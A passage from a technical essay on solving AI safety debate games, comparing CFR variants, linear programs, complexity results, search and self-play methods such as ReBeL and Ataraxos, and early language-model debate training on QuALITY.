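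Predictive CFR+ uses the latest regrets as a prediction of the next ones, temporarily adding them to the totals a second time before choosing a strategy. It is the fastest method on most benchmarks but does less well on poker games, and Zhang and colleagues point to a 3×3 game where its gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T. They attribute this to the regret totals, which can shrink and make the strategy change abruptly. Their variant, IREG-PRM+, never lets the overall size of the totals decrease, and its gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T in any two-player zero-sum game written as a payoff table.

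The same rate holds for CFR on a game tree if, in some equilibrium, each player has a positive probability of making the moves that lead to each of its own information sets. The claim-and-challenge debate meets this condition because each debater moves only once. A longer debate might not, for example if Alice has information sets that follow a claim she would never make in equilibrium. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, no algorithm performed best on every game, and an ordinary gradient method with an adaptive step size did about as well as their new variant.

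### When the latest strategy is good enough

Every method so far needs a running average of its strategies for its main guarantee, so it must store a second strategy alongside the latest one. Keeping only the latest strategy would save memory, but with either CFR+'s update rule or the predictive one, the latest strategy never converges on some 3×3 games.

Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* that halving the prediction fixes this when the players update in turn. For payoff tables, they prove that the average strategies converge to equilibrium at the 1/T rate and that the latest strategies converge to a single equilibrium. They also construct a game in which the same rule fails if both players update at once. On 15 benchmark game trees, the halved prediction usually reached the target exploitability in fewer iterations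 and less time than the full prediction. The full prediction has no general convergence guarantee when players update in turn, but Obscuro, the first program to beat the best humans at a chess variant with hidden pieces, uses it.

*Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives the fastest proven rate for an unmodified method of this kind, IREG-PRM+. If the equilibrium is unique and a condition on the final step size holds, the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor in each iteration, so ten correct digits take only about twice as long as five. Li and Huang tested 216 random games and could determine the limit numerically in 184, and the condition held in all of those. This proof also covers only payoff tables. On game trees, Zhang and colleagues observed similarly fast convergence for most of the algorithms they tested but had no explanation.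 Anyone who uses the latest strategy to solve a debate should therefore measure its exploitability and keep the average as a fallback.

### Choosing between CFR and the linear program

For a debate as small as the example, the linear program is better because its solution is exact. CFR becomes attractive as the tree grows, mainly because it needs less memory. It stores a regret total and an average for each move at each information set and can recompute the payoffs as it walks through the tree, while the linear program needs a payoff entry for every leaf, plus working space for the solver.

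How much this saves depends on how much the players cannot see. Among Lanctot and colleagues' test games, a simple poker game had 22.4 million positions but only about 2,000 information sets, while a version of noughts and crosses with hidden moves had 70 million positions and 16 million information sets. Debates are closer to the second case, because each new transcript creates new information sets. If Alice has read one of 20 passages and Bob doesn't know which, each of his information sets covers up to 20 positions, while each of hers covers one. When there are too many information sets to store, a neural network can estimate the regrets. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the discounted and predictive variants to this approach.

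The linear program is usually the better choice when precision matters and the tree fits in memory. Each further decimal digit takes 100 times as many CFR iterations at the 1/√T rate, and ten times as many at the 1/T rate. But a debate solver rarely needs many digits. If the estimated verdict at each leaf could be off by 0.05, the value of the game could be off by 0.05 too, so reducing the gap to 0.0001 would be of little use.

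Sampling matters most when verdicts take a lot of compute. A linear program for the full tree needs the payoff at every leaf before it can start, whereas Monte Carlo CFR needs a verdict only when it visits a leaf. Sampling therefore suits debates where the judge is a large model or the tree is too big to traverse even once. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* notes that the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus used variants of Monte Carlo CFR to compute their basic strategies for this reason.

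### How CFR goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to save the last strategy instead of the average. After 100 iterations of the example, Bob's current strategy is never to challenge. Against it, Alice could claim support every time and average 1, three times the value of the game, whereas Bob's average strategy limits her to 0.335. The last strategy's exploitability keeps rising and falling, while the average strategy's falls steadily. If the average strategy doesn't improve, the solver may be averaging move probabilities without the weights.

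Sampling noise is harder to recognise. If the solver samples a leaf once in 1,000 iterations, it multiplies that leaf's payoff by 1,000 each time, so one rare verdict can change a strategy abruptly. Leaves it has not yet sampled have had no effect. Typical signs of sampling noise are sudden jumps in the regret totals and different strategies from runs with different random seeds. The regret measured from the samples can also be low when the true regret is high, so the solver should check exploitability with a full best-response calculation where the tree is small enough.

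CFR also runs without an error message on games its guarantee doesn't cover. Suppose a developer rewards both debaters for citing different documents. Each gets 3 if Alice cites the first document and Bob the second, 1 if they do the reverse, and 0 if they cite the same one. If they alternate between the two rewarded outcomes, each averages 2. Neither has positive regret, because always citing the same document would have averaged at most 1.5. But each debater's average strategy is to toss a coin, and against Bob's coin toss, Alice gets 1.5 on average by always citing the first document and only 1 by tossing a coin herself. The average strategies are therefore not an equilibrium, because averaging each debater's choices separately loses the coordination between them.

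In games like this, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which no player would gain by committing to a fixed strategy before seeing which part of the pattern comes next. The same is true with three or more players, including a debate whose judge adapts to the debaters. A best-response calculation reveals the problem by finding a profitable deviation from the average strategies even though every player's regret is close to zero. In a two-player zero-sum debate, however, the gains from the two best responses must together equal the sum of the average regrets.

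The guarantee that average play will approach equilibrium fails if a debater forgets part of the debate, because the regrets at separate information sets then no longer add up as the proof requires. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) uses regret matching in such cases as a general optimisation method, without that guarantee.

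## What each solver costs on a text debate

Suppose a debate has six turns, Alice speaks first, and each debater has ten candidate statements on every turn. The debate is about one of 1,000 equally likely passages, which the judge reads before ruling. If both debaters have read the passage, a solver may need fewer than 2,000 verdicts to find the value of the game. If only Alice has read it, the linear program needs a billion verdicts.

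### Counting a small debate

With open evidence, the solver can ignore the 999 passages not used in the debate. Ten choices on each of six turns give 10^6 transcripts, each a leaf of the game tree. Alpha-beta pruning evaluates 10^3 + 10^3 − 1 = 1,999 leaves at best and all million at worst. It stores only one line of play at a time, which is six statements with a few numbers attached to each.

If Bob has not read the passage, his best reply depends on what Alice would have said if she had read a different passage, so the solver must handle all the passages in one tree of 1,000 × 10^6 = 10^9 leaves. The table counts each debater's information sets, which are the situations the debater can tell apart, on each turn. Each information set adds ten sequences, one for each available statement.

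| Turn | Speaker | Information sets | New sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | 1,000 passages | 10^4 |
| 2 | Bob | 10 transcripts | 10^2 |
| 3 | Alice | 1,000 passages × 10^2 transcripts | 10^6 |
| 4 | Bob | 10^3 transcripts | 10^4 |
| 5 | Alice | 1,000 passages × 10^4 transcripts | 10^8 |
| 6 | Bob | 10^5 transcripts | 10^6 |

Alice has 101,010,001 sequences and Bob has 1,010,101, counting the empty sequence for each. The full table of pure strategies would have 10^111,000 rows for Alice, even after merging equivalent plans.

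CFR stores about 204 million regret totals and averages, which take 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. The linear program's billion payoffs take 12 gigabytes at 12 bytes each (for the number and its place in the matrix), not counting the software's working space.

The time needed for verdicts may be a bigger constraint than memory. If a judge model takes one second per verdict, 1,999 verdicts take 33 minutes on one machine and a billion take almost 32 years. That is about 500,000 times as long, with a factor of 1,000 from the 1,000 passages and a factor of 500 from the loss of pruning. Finding optimal play for every passage would require running the open solver 1,000 times, but the runs are independent and together need only about two million verdicts at best.

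A judge that takes a lot of compute to run also reduces CFR's memory advantage. Basic CFR visits every leaf in every iteration, so it must either rerun the judge for the same billion verdicts each time or store them. Storing them as four-byte probabilities takes another 4 gigabytes.

The memory each solver needs also depends on who has the private evidence. If Bob had read the passage and Alice had not, he would have about 1.01 × 10^9 sequences, because he speaks last and most of his sequences end on the last turn. CFR's tables would be ten times as large, although the tree would be the same size. If each debater had a private passage drawn from 1,000 possibilities, the tree would have 10^12 leaves. CFR's tables would take about 9 gigabytes, without stored verdicts, and the linear program's payoffs would take about 12 terabytes.

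All these counts depend on the passage affecting the verdict. If the judge never consulted it and Alice could make the same ten statements whatever it contained, the solver could omit it and use the earlier tree with a million leaves.

### The same debate in free text

Real debaters do not choose from a list of ten statements. A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and statements of 100 tokens, the number of possible statements per turn is

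(10^5)^100 = 10^500.

Six turns give 10^3000 transcripts, and alpha-beta would still have to read about 2 × 10^1500 of them at best.

Even without the gibberish, which makes up almost all of those statements, the tree is too large to search. If only two tokens were sensible at each point, there would still be 2^100 statements per turn, or about 10^30, and alpha-beta would have to evaluate about 4 × 10^90 leaves in its best case. A solver that had evaluated a billion billion leaves per second since the beginning of the universe would have evaluated about 4 × 10^35.

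Although the sequence-form linear program grows only linearly with the tree, it would still need 10^3003 payoffs for the free-text debate with 1,000 hidden passages. With open evidence, a depth-first solver would need far less memory, storing only about 600 tokens and a few values, whereas Bob alone would have about 10^3000 sequences in the hidden version. But the open solver would never finish, so neither kind of debate can be solved exactly at this size.

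### What it took to solve checkers, Othello and poker

The largest solved games give some idea of the practical limit. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, and *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reported the same result for Othello. Both solutions are weak, meaning they give a strategy for getting at least a draw from the starting position but do not cover every position that could arise.

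Among games with hidden information, the best comparison is heads-up limit Texas hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) computed a strategy so close to equilibrium that they call the game "essentially weakly solved."

| | Checkers | Othello | Heads-up limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Open | Open | Hidden cards |
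| Size | 5 × 10^20 positions | About 10^28 positions | 3.16 × 10^17 states, 3.19 × 10^14 information sets |
| Work | About 10^14 positions searched forwards, plus 3.9 × 10^13 endgame positions | 1.5 × 10^18 positions searched | 1,579 passes over 1.38 × 10^13 information sets |
| Storage | 237 GB of endgames and 10^7 positions of the proof | Results for 1.5 × 10^9 positions | 10.9 TB (262 TB uncompressed) |
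| Result | Exact: a draw | Exact: a draw | Approximate: the dealer wins 0.0877 to 0.0897 big blinds per game |

Many hold'em hands differ only in their suits and are strategically identical, so the solver worked on fewer information sets than the full game has. The big blind is the unit of stakes.

Checkers has about 1,600 times as many positions as Hold'em has states, but the Hold'em solution takes up about 46 times as much storage. The checkers solver examined roughly one in every 3.6 million positions and the Othello solver one in every 6.6 billion, while CFR+ updated every Hold'em information set in every iteration.

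Hold'em and Othello took similar amounts of computing time, even though Othello has about 30 billion times as many positions as hold'em has states. Hold'em took 900 core-years on 2.1 GHz processors. Othello took roughly 1,600 core-years at 2.5 GHz, based on the search speed that Takizawa reports. The comparison is rough because the processors were of different generations.

The checkers team also saved storage by keeping only the top of the proof tree, because the complete tree would have needed many tens of terabytes. When someone asks about a line of play beyond the stored part, the program recomputes the rest in about two minutes. The solver could also send a position to one computer, get back a proven value, and never examine that position again.

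The hold'em solver couldn't divide the work as cleanly, because the right play in one part of the game depends on how likely each player is to hold each hand when they reach it. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) reports that the solver split the game into 110,565 parts. In every iteration, it sent up to 2,352 probabilities to each part and received the same number of values back.

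To fit the tables on disk, the researchers rounded the numbers to integers, sorted similar hands together and compressed the results. They also discarded the average strategy because direct measurement showed that the latest one was less exploitable, although no theorem guaranteed this.

The hold'em solution is also approximate, with an exploitability of 0.000986 big blinds per game. The researchers chose their standard of accuracy by imagining an opponent who knows the best counter-strategy and plays 200 games an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After those 61 million or so games, a test at 95% confidence still could not distinguish an exploitability below about 0.00105 big blinds per game from luck.

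CFR made much larger games solvable. According to Bowling and colleagues' history of poker solving, the linear program solved Rhode Island hold'em, a simplified game with 3.94 million information sets, in 2005. By 2012, CFR had handled simplified games with 38 billion. The small debate with 1,000 hidden passages has 10.2 million information sets, more than the 2005 game, though current computers have much more memory.

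Checkers and Othello were easier to solve because different sequences of moves often lead to the same position. Othello, for example, has about 10^58 possible games but only about 10^28 positions. In checkers, captures also lead quickly to endings with ten pieces or fewer, whose values the solver could look up. Positions don't repeat this way in a debate because the transcript only gets longer, so there are as many final positions as transcripts unless the judge ignores the order of the statements.

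With perfect ordering, a search as large as the one for Othello could cover about 900,000 statements per turn in a six-turn debate with open evidence. Twenty yes-or-no choices of wording produce more than that. With 1,000 hidden passages, CFR tables as large as hold'em's before compression would cover only about 120 statements per turn. Both estimates are optimistic, because the Othello program examined about 12 million positions per second for each gigahertz of a processor core, and a language model takes much longer to judge one transcript.

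Even in poker, a larger choice of moves makes a game too large to solve exactly. No-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 6.38 × 10^161 information sets, according to a figure from Tuomas Sandholm in Inside Science. Bowling told Inside Science that the game would probably never be solved.

### Open debates with short rules

A free-text debate has a game tree too large to write down, but a short set of rules specifies the order of turns, the length of a statement and a program for the judge. Complexity theorists therefore ask how the computation needed to find the winner grows with n, the length of the question.

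Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer worked out in 1981 which questions an open debate can settle. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes their model as an open debate over a yes-or-no question between two players with unlimited computing power, with a referee who decides at the end. If the number of turns, the length of the statements and the referee's running time are all polynomial in n, such debates can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE.

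The proof shows that a depth-first solver needs only polynomial memory and that any problem in PSPACE can be turned into a debate of this kind. An efficient method for solving every open debate would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE efficiently. Researchers consider it very unlikely that such a method exists, but they have not ruled it out.

Irving and colleagues base their 2018 theorem on the second half and illustrate it with the number of primes up to x. Alice states the total and the number of primes in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, she must also be wrong about one of the halves, so Bob names that half and she divides it again. Eventually they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For a 100-digit x, this takes about 330 rounds, while the best known way of computing the original total takes around 10^50 steps.

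The theorem implies that debate can help a judge settle very hard questions only because it can be just as hard for the solver to find the winning arguments.

If the number of turns is fixed while the question grows, the problem falls within the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with P and NP and lies inside PSPACE. Irving and colleagues place six-turn debates at the sixth level. This still gives no efficient algorithm, because even a one-turn debate is as hard as any problem in NP.

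Many changes that seem to simplify the debate leave it just as hard to solve. Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) showed that the class is still PSPACE when the judge flips only a few coins and reads a constant number of bits of the debate, provided the debaters encode their statements suitably. The class is also still PSPACE if Bob chooses his statements at random, so computing Alice's best response to a random opponent can be as hard as solving the whole game.

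Accepting an approximate answer does not help in the worst case either. For one family of games against a random opponent, Feigenbaum cites a proof that it is PSPACE-hard to tell whether the strategic player can win with certainty or has almost no chance of winning.

### Hidden evidence and forgetting

*A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studies games whose players lack information or memory. Every message goes through the referee, who decides how much of it to show the other player. The players may randomise, and the referee's question is whether the value of the game is at least ½.

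If both players have hidden information and perfect recall, these games can settle exactly the problems in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The upper limit holds because a game of polynomial length has a tree of at most exponential size, so the linear program can solve it in exponential time.

EXP contains all of PSPACE, because a computation with polynomial memory can run for only exponentially many steps before it repeats a state. Nobody has proved that EXP is larger. Some problems in EXP provably have no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm, but the same claim about PSPACE is still a conjecture.

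Feige and Kilian later asked whether the problem is easier when a rough estimate is enough, because the game's value is guaranteed to be either at least 2/3 or at most 1/3. The complexity is still EXP with polynomially many rounds, but only PSPACE with a single round in which both players answer at the same time. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* notes that little was known about the cases in between, and a six-turn debate with a hidden passage is one of them.

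The results for EXP also cover the case where each player knows things the other does not. They give an upper limit on the difficulty of a debate in which only Alice has private evidence, but do not prove that such debates are as hard as the general case.

Forgetting raises the limit again. If only the player arguing for yes forgets, the class becomes NEXP, where a yes answer may need a proof of exponential length. If only the player arguing for no forgets, the class becomes coNEXP, where a no answer may need a proof of that length. Feigenbaum and colleagues have a nearly complete answer for the case where both forget. A judge can use this kind of forgetting deliberately by questioning separate copies of a debater.

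### What the worst case implies for training

These theorems make it very unlikely that any training method can reach near-optimal play efficiently for every possible judge and question. Such a method could efficiently solve every problem in PSPACE, or in EXP if the evidence is hidden and the debate can have many rounds. A developer who claims that training has found an approximate equilibrium therefore needs measurements of the trained debaters or an argument about the particular questions, not just a large model and a long training run.

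The theorems don't show that training will fail on the questions people care about, because the hardest cases use judges that theorists designed to encode difficult puzzles. Ordinary questions may have much more structure. The results also describe how the required computation grows as questions get longer, so they set no limit for a single game of fixed size. An exponential algorithm may finish if the debate is small, and even a polynomial one may take too long on a large debate.

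Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They base their hopes for training on systems such as AlphaZero, which learned to play Go at a superhuman level without solving it. Training can therefore produce strong play in games far too large to solve, but beating people does not prove that a strategy is close to optimal.

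The step from PSPACE to EXP compares the computing resources needed to solve the hardest games exactly or to a fixed accuracy. It doesn't show that debaters will learn less well when evidence is hidden, because a neural network learns from a sample of debates and never builds the full table. The practical difference depends on how well the network generalises from the transcripts it has seen to the many more it hasn't.

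## Approximate methods for debates too large to enumerate

A free-text debate is too large to solve exactly, so developers have to approximate. They can limit the debaters to a short list of statements, search a few turns ahead with a learned estimate of the verdict, or train the debaters against each other without any search. Theorists have also asked what would be possible if a language model could supply the best reply to any record of past play. Each approach lacks some of the guarantees of an exact solution.

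### Solving a game of candidate statements

A language model can write a few candidate statements for each turn, and a solver can treat those as the only moves. With ten candidates per turn, a six-turn debate has a million transcripts, which is few enough for the exact methods.

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob et al., 2023) solves a small game of this kind, though its players cooperate. One player is told to give either a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one from a list of candidates. The other sees only the answer and guesses which instruction the first player received. Both score if the guess is right. They could score perfectly by using an arbitrary code, so the method penalises them for moving away from the language model's original probabilities. The solution ranks the candidates by how well the two players agree on them, but this ranking does not show whether an opponent could refute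 them.

*States as Strings as Strategies* (Gemp and colleagues, 2024) instead shortens the list of moves by making each move an instruction to the language model, such as which tone to adopt. The model then writes the text. The solver chooses among only a handful of instructions, so it can find only the arguments that those instructions would produce.

A solution of the small game is an equilibrium only among the listed moves. In the simultaneous round described earlier, Alice argues from cost or safety, Bob rebuts one of the two, and her equilibrium mixture wins half the time. Suppose the list left out a rebuttal that addresses both arguments and leaves Alice a 0.3 chance if she argues from cost and 0.45 if she argues from safety. Against it, her mixture wins only

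¼ · 0.3 + ¾ · 0.45 ≈ 0.41.

With the new rebuttal on the list, Alice should argue from cost one time in eleven, which guarantees her about 0.44. Adding an argument missing from her own list could instead raise the value. The small game's value of 0.5 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the value of the full game.

If only Alice is restricted to a list of texts and Bob can say anything, the game's value to Alice is a lower bound on her value in the full game, because she has only lost options. But computing this bound requires finding Bob's best response among all possible texts, which are too numerous to enumerate.

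Fresh samples give a weaker, statistical guarantee. If Bob's model writes 300 new replies and none holds Alice's mixture below 0.5, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of that model's replies would do so. A Bob trained to win could still learn to produce those rare replies.

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, solves the small game, finds each player's best response in the full game, adds both responses to the lists and repeats. Once neither best response improves on the current value, the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* points out that this can take many rounds, and that with neural networks each round requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem.

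### Searching ahead when the evidence is open

If both debaters see all the evidence, a solver can look a few turns ahead and replace the rest of the tree with an estimate. The Go program AlphaGo and its successors do this by combining Monte Carlo tree search with deep reinforcement learning, as *Learning to Play* (2026) explains. One successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself.

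1. A network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result.
2. The search uses the probabilities to decide which moves to explore, and the estimates to avoid playing every line to the end.
3. The program plays games against itself, choosing its moves by search.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the games' results.

In a debate, a language model could read the evidence and the transcript, propose ten statements at each turn, and estimate the verdict. Looking two turns ahead would then take 100 estimates.

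Minimax search with estimated position values suits open evidence because the value of a position depends only on the evidence and the transcript. Errors in the estimates don't grow with search depth. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the true value, the minimax result is too, because taking a maximum or minimum never increases the largest error.

Searching for the highest estimate introduces a bias, however. Suppose Alice has ten statements that would each win half the time, and the estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.65 on average, so the search overstates her chance of winning. AlphaZero corrects such errors by playing games to the end, where the rules of Go determine the result. A debate ends with the judge's verdict, so finishing more debates can correct the network's predictions of the verdict but not the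 judge's own mistakes.

### Searching ahead when evidence is hidden

With hidden evidence, the transcript alone doesn't determine the value of a position. In the claim-and-challenge debate, suppose Alice has claimed support and Bob believes the claim is true with probability β. Accepting costs him 1, and challenging costs him 2β − 2(1 − β) = 4β − 2 on average. The position is therefore worth

V(β) = min(1, 4β − 2)

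to Alice. It is worth −2 if Bob is sure that the claim is false, 0 if he thinks it equally likely to be true or false, and 1 once β reaches ¾. The transcript is the same in all three cases. The right β depends on how often Alice makes false claims, so it depends on the strategy that the solver is trying to find.

ReBeL, a poker program that Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues presented in 2020, adds these probabilities to the description of a position. The expanded description, called a public belief state, has a well-defined value that a network can learn to estimate. Student of Games, a later system, applies a related method to chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard.

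The belief is still not enough to choose a move. In equilibrium β is ¾, so Bob loses 1 whether he accepts or challenges, and a search from that position alone would rate any mixture of the two as equally good. But if he always accepted, Alice could exploit him by always claiming support. DeepStack, a program from 2017 that reached expert level at no-limit poker, deals with this by keeping track of how much the opponent could already expect with each possible hand. Here, Alice can expect −1 without support and 5/3 with it. Bob's challenge rate q must not let her exceed either figure, so

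1 − 3q ≤ −1 and 1 + q ≤ 5/3.

Only q = 2/3 satisfies both.

Public-belief methods become impractical when there are too many hidden possibilities. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that these methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A player in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands, while a player in the board game Stratego secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways, far too many for these methods.

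The debate with 1,000 possible passages would be manageable because a belief consists of only 1,000 probabilities. But if Alice holds a 500-token document, with only two sensible tokens at each point, there are about 3 × 10^150 possible documents. A solver could group them by the facts that matter to the judge. Twenty independent yes-or-no facts give about a million combinations, roughly 800 times the number of hold'em hands. With 110 facts, there are about as many combinations as there are arrangements in Stratego. If Bob also has private documents, the solver needs a belief about those too.

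A short list of candidate documents would save memory, but if the real document isn't on the list, the solver gives it zero probability.

### Self-play in Stratego

DeepNash, which Google DeepMind (2022) announced as an expert-level Stratego player, does not use search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the number of private arrangements makes search intractable. Stratego has more than 10^66 possible deployments, counting both players' pieces, according to Popular Science's *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*.

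In games with hidden information, simple self-play can cycle through strategies without settling, as Alice and Bob did with fixed strategies in the bridge debate. DeepNash counters this with regularisation, a penalty for moving too far from a reference strategy. After a set number of training steps, the latest network becomes the new reference, and this repeats until the reference stops changing. *Stratego Master* reports that DeepNash won 97.1% of 800 games against the strongest Stratego programs on the Gravon platform and 84% of its games against the platform's human experts.

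Ataraxos, the program by Sokota and colleagues, is much stronger than DeepNash and brings back search in a limited form. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1, even though only Niemeijer could adapt between games. Its main training run lasted a week on 16 H100 processors and covered 163 million games. The run cost about 1/500 as much as DeepNash's and used 1/30 as many games.

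The researchers trained the program with strong regularisation and large updates at first, then gradually reduced both. When they reduced the regularisation too quickly, play improved fast but became predictable and often easy to exploit.

Ataraxos has a second network, trained after self-play, that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. It was trained on recorded games in which the true arrangement was known. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements from this belief network and plays candidate moves forward under each. In the match it ran 1,000 of these playouts per move, each 40 moves deep, and took about 1.26 seconds per move. During a playout, the move network chooses for both players using only what each could see, so the search avoids the strategy fusion that occurs when a solver treats every sampled arrangement as open information.

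A similar debater would need a language model that could write plausible versions of the hidden document from the transcript so far. Developers could train it on self-play debates, where they have the actual document. But its guesses would reflect how the self-play opponent uses its evidence, so they could be badly wrong for an opponent who withholds different information.

The amount of training would also be hard to match. Ataraxos played about 163 million games. The same number of debates, each with six 100-token statements, would require about 98 billion tokens and 163 million verdicts. By comparison, the Stratego simulator was designed to make roughly 10 million board updates per second.

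### Whether specialised methods are necessary

Neither Stratego program uses counterfactual regret minimisation. This has fuelled a dispute about whether large games with hidden information need specialised algorithms or just careful use of ordinary policy gradients. A policy-gradient method adjusts a network so that moves which did better than expected become more likely. One variant, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next strategy to maximise

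expected payoff − α · (distance from a reference strategy) − (1/η) · (distance from the current strategy).

The α term keeps play varied, and the η term limits the size of each step. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

The penalty changes which strategies the debaters settle on. If the reference is uniform play, each debater ends up choosing moves with probabilities proportional to e^(payoff/α). For the claim-and-challenge debate, this gives the following rates.

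| α | False claims when Alice has no support | Claims that Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 61% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 67% |
| Exact equilibrium | 33% | 67% |

Starting with a large α and lowering it therefore gives stable learning at first and more accurate play later.

*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* compares three ordinary policy-gradient methods with neural versions of fictitious play, double oracle and CFR, and with the method behind DeepNash. Fictitious play repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. The researchers did 7,000 training runs on five games, which have about 6 to 27 million information sets each, few enough to measure exploitability exactly. They tried 50 settings for each method on each game, then reran the best five with new random seeds.

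None of the specialised methods outperformed the policy gradients. The neural CFR method did badly in every game, and double oracle did badly in most. Fictitious play and DeepNash's method occasionally matched the policy gradients but usually did worse.

The researchers say they have not proved their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar, they tested only one version of each specialised approach, and all the methods were still improving when training stopped. They expected policy gradients to perform best, so they published the full tuning results.

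A test in a very different game supports them. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play a real-time strategy game in which each player sees only the area around their own territory. They used a standard policy-gradient method, and the network always played against its current version. Apart from a bonus for varied play, they rewarded only wins and losses. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Lisý and Schmid had both worked on DeepStack, so they knew the specialised methods well.

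Tabular CFR, a form of regret minimisation, is still the better choice for a debate small enough to fit in memory. It also produced the near-optimal strategies used as a reference in the comparison of neural methods. For larger games, the evidence favours policy gradients, though it comes from board games and video games with short lists of legal moves.

These methods still have only partial theoretical guarantees. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, give the first proof that a policy-gradient method in self-play approaches a regularised equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games with imperfect information. "Best-iterate" means that some strategy produced during training comes close to that equilibrium, but not necessarily the last one, so a developer still has to identify which.

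### A language model as a best-response oracle

In this branch of theory, an oracle is a subroutine that solves a hard problem in a single step. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, treat a debate as a payoff table with N strategies per player and assume an AI model can find the best response to an opponent's past strategies. Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, suggests that N might be 2^1000.

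Even a perfect oracle of this kind is not enough. Hazan and Koren had already proved that, without further structure in the game, an algorithm whose work per round grows only with log N can't avoid total regret of order √N. For N = 2^1000, that is about 3 × 10^150, so average regret could stay high for longer than anyone could run the algorithm.

An opponent can exploit exact best responses because they are predictable. Suppose Alice always picks whichever of her two arguments, cost or safety, has the better record, and Bob works out her choice and rebuts it. In the long run she uses each argument half the time, and wins with probability 0.2 when she argues cost and 0.4 when she argues safety, for an average of 0.3. Either argument alone would have averaged 0.5 against the same rebuttals, so her regret stays at 0.2 per round however long they play.

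Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader, which Kalai and Vempala analysed in 2005, adds a random bonus to each strategy's past total before picking the highest. The bonus rarely matters when one strategy is far ahead, but it makes the choice unpredictable when two are close. With an oracle that can include this noise, the expected regret after T rounds is of order

√(T log N).

For N = 2^1000, ln N is about 693. Ignoring constant factors, average regret falls to 0.05 after about 280,000 rounds of one oracle call each. If both debaters use this algorithm in a zero-sum debate, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that controls a stronger form of regret. It is useful when payoffs are not zero-sum, but it needs more than T oracle calls per round.

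Log N is small only if a strategy is a single text. In the six-turn free-text debate, a complete strategy for Bob must include a reply to everything Alice might say. Even after merging equivalent plans, the strategy covers about 10^1500 situations, so log N is larger than 10^1500 and the bound is useless. A developer could apply the method to one turn at a time, but would then need a reliable value for the rest of the debate.

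Chen and colleagues also consider games where only a few statements matter. If r statements earn nearly the full reward and the rest earn almost nothing, their algorithm soon concentrates on those r. Debates are similar in that most sentences are irrelevant. But in their example, the r good statements succeed whatever the opponent does, so the example doesn't account for refutation.

Their experiment tests the value of noise, not the algorithm itself. GPT-3.5 debated 100 questions from the easier part of QuALITY for up to five rounds, with another copy as the judge. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer. The researchers tried adding random errors to the probabilities shown to the debaters, sampling the debaters' words at random instead of always taking the most likely word, and doing both. All three increased the share of correct verdicts, and the increase from doing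 both was statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.045). This is weak evidence that noise helps, because the experiment tested three treatments on only 100 questions. The debaters also never learned from earlier debates, so the experiment provides little evidence about convergence to equilibrium.

The theorem requires adding a random bonus to each statement's payoff against the opponent's past play. Ordinary sampling from a language model is instead equivalent to adding a suitable random bonus to each statement's log-probability and choosing the statement with the highest total. Log-probability measures how likely the model is to write a statement, which may have little to do with how often that statement wins. Hazan says the algorithm is not yet practical, but he expects the ideas behind it to improve debate.

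### How developers have trained language-model debaters

Early work trained debaters on a two-answer version of QuALITY, assigning each debater the wrong answer half the time. Radhakrishnan reported results from Anthropic in 2023. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer the better of two responses. They found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but that training a single consultant to persuade the judge brought no such benefit.

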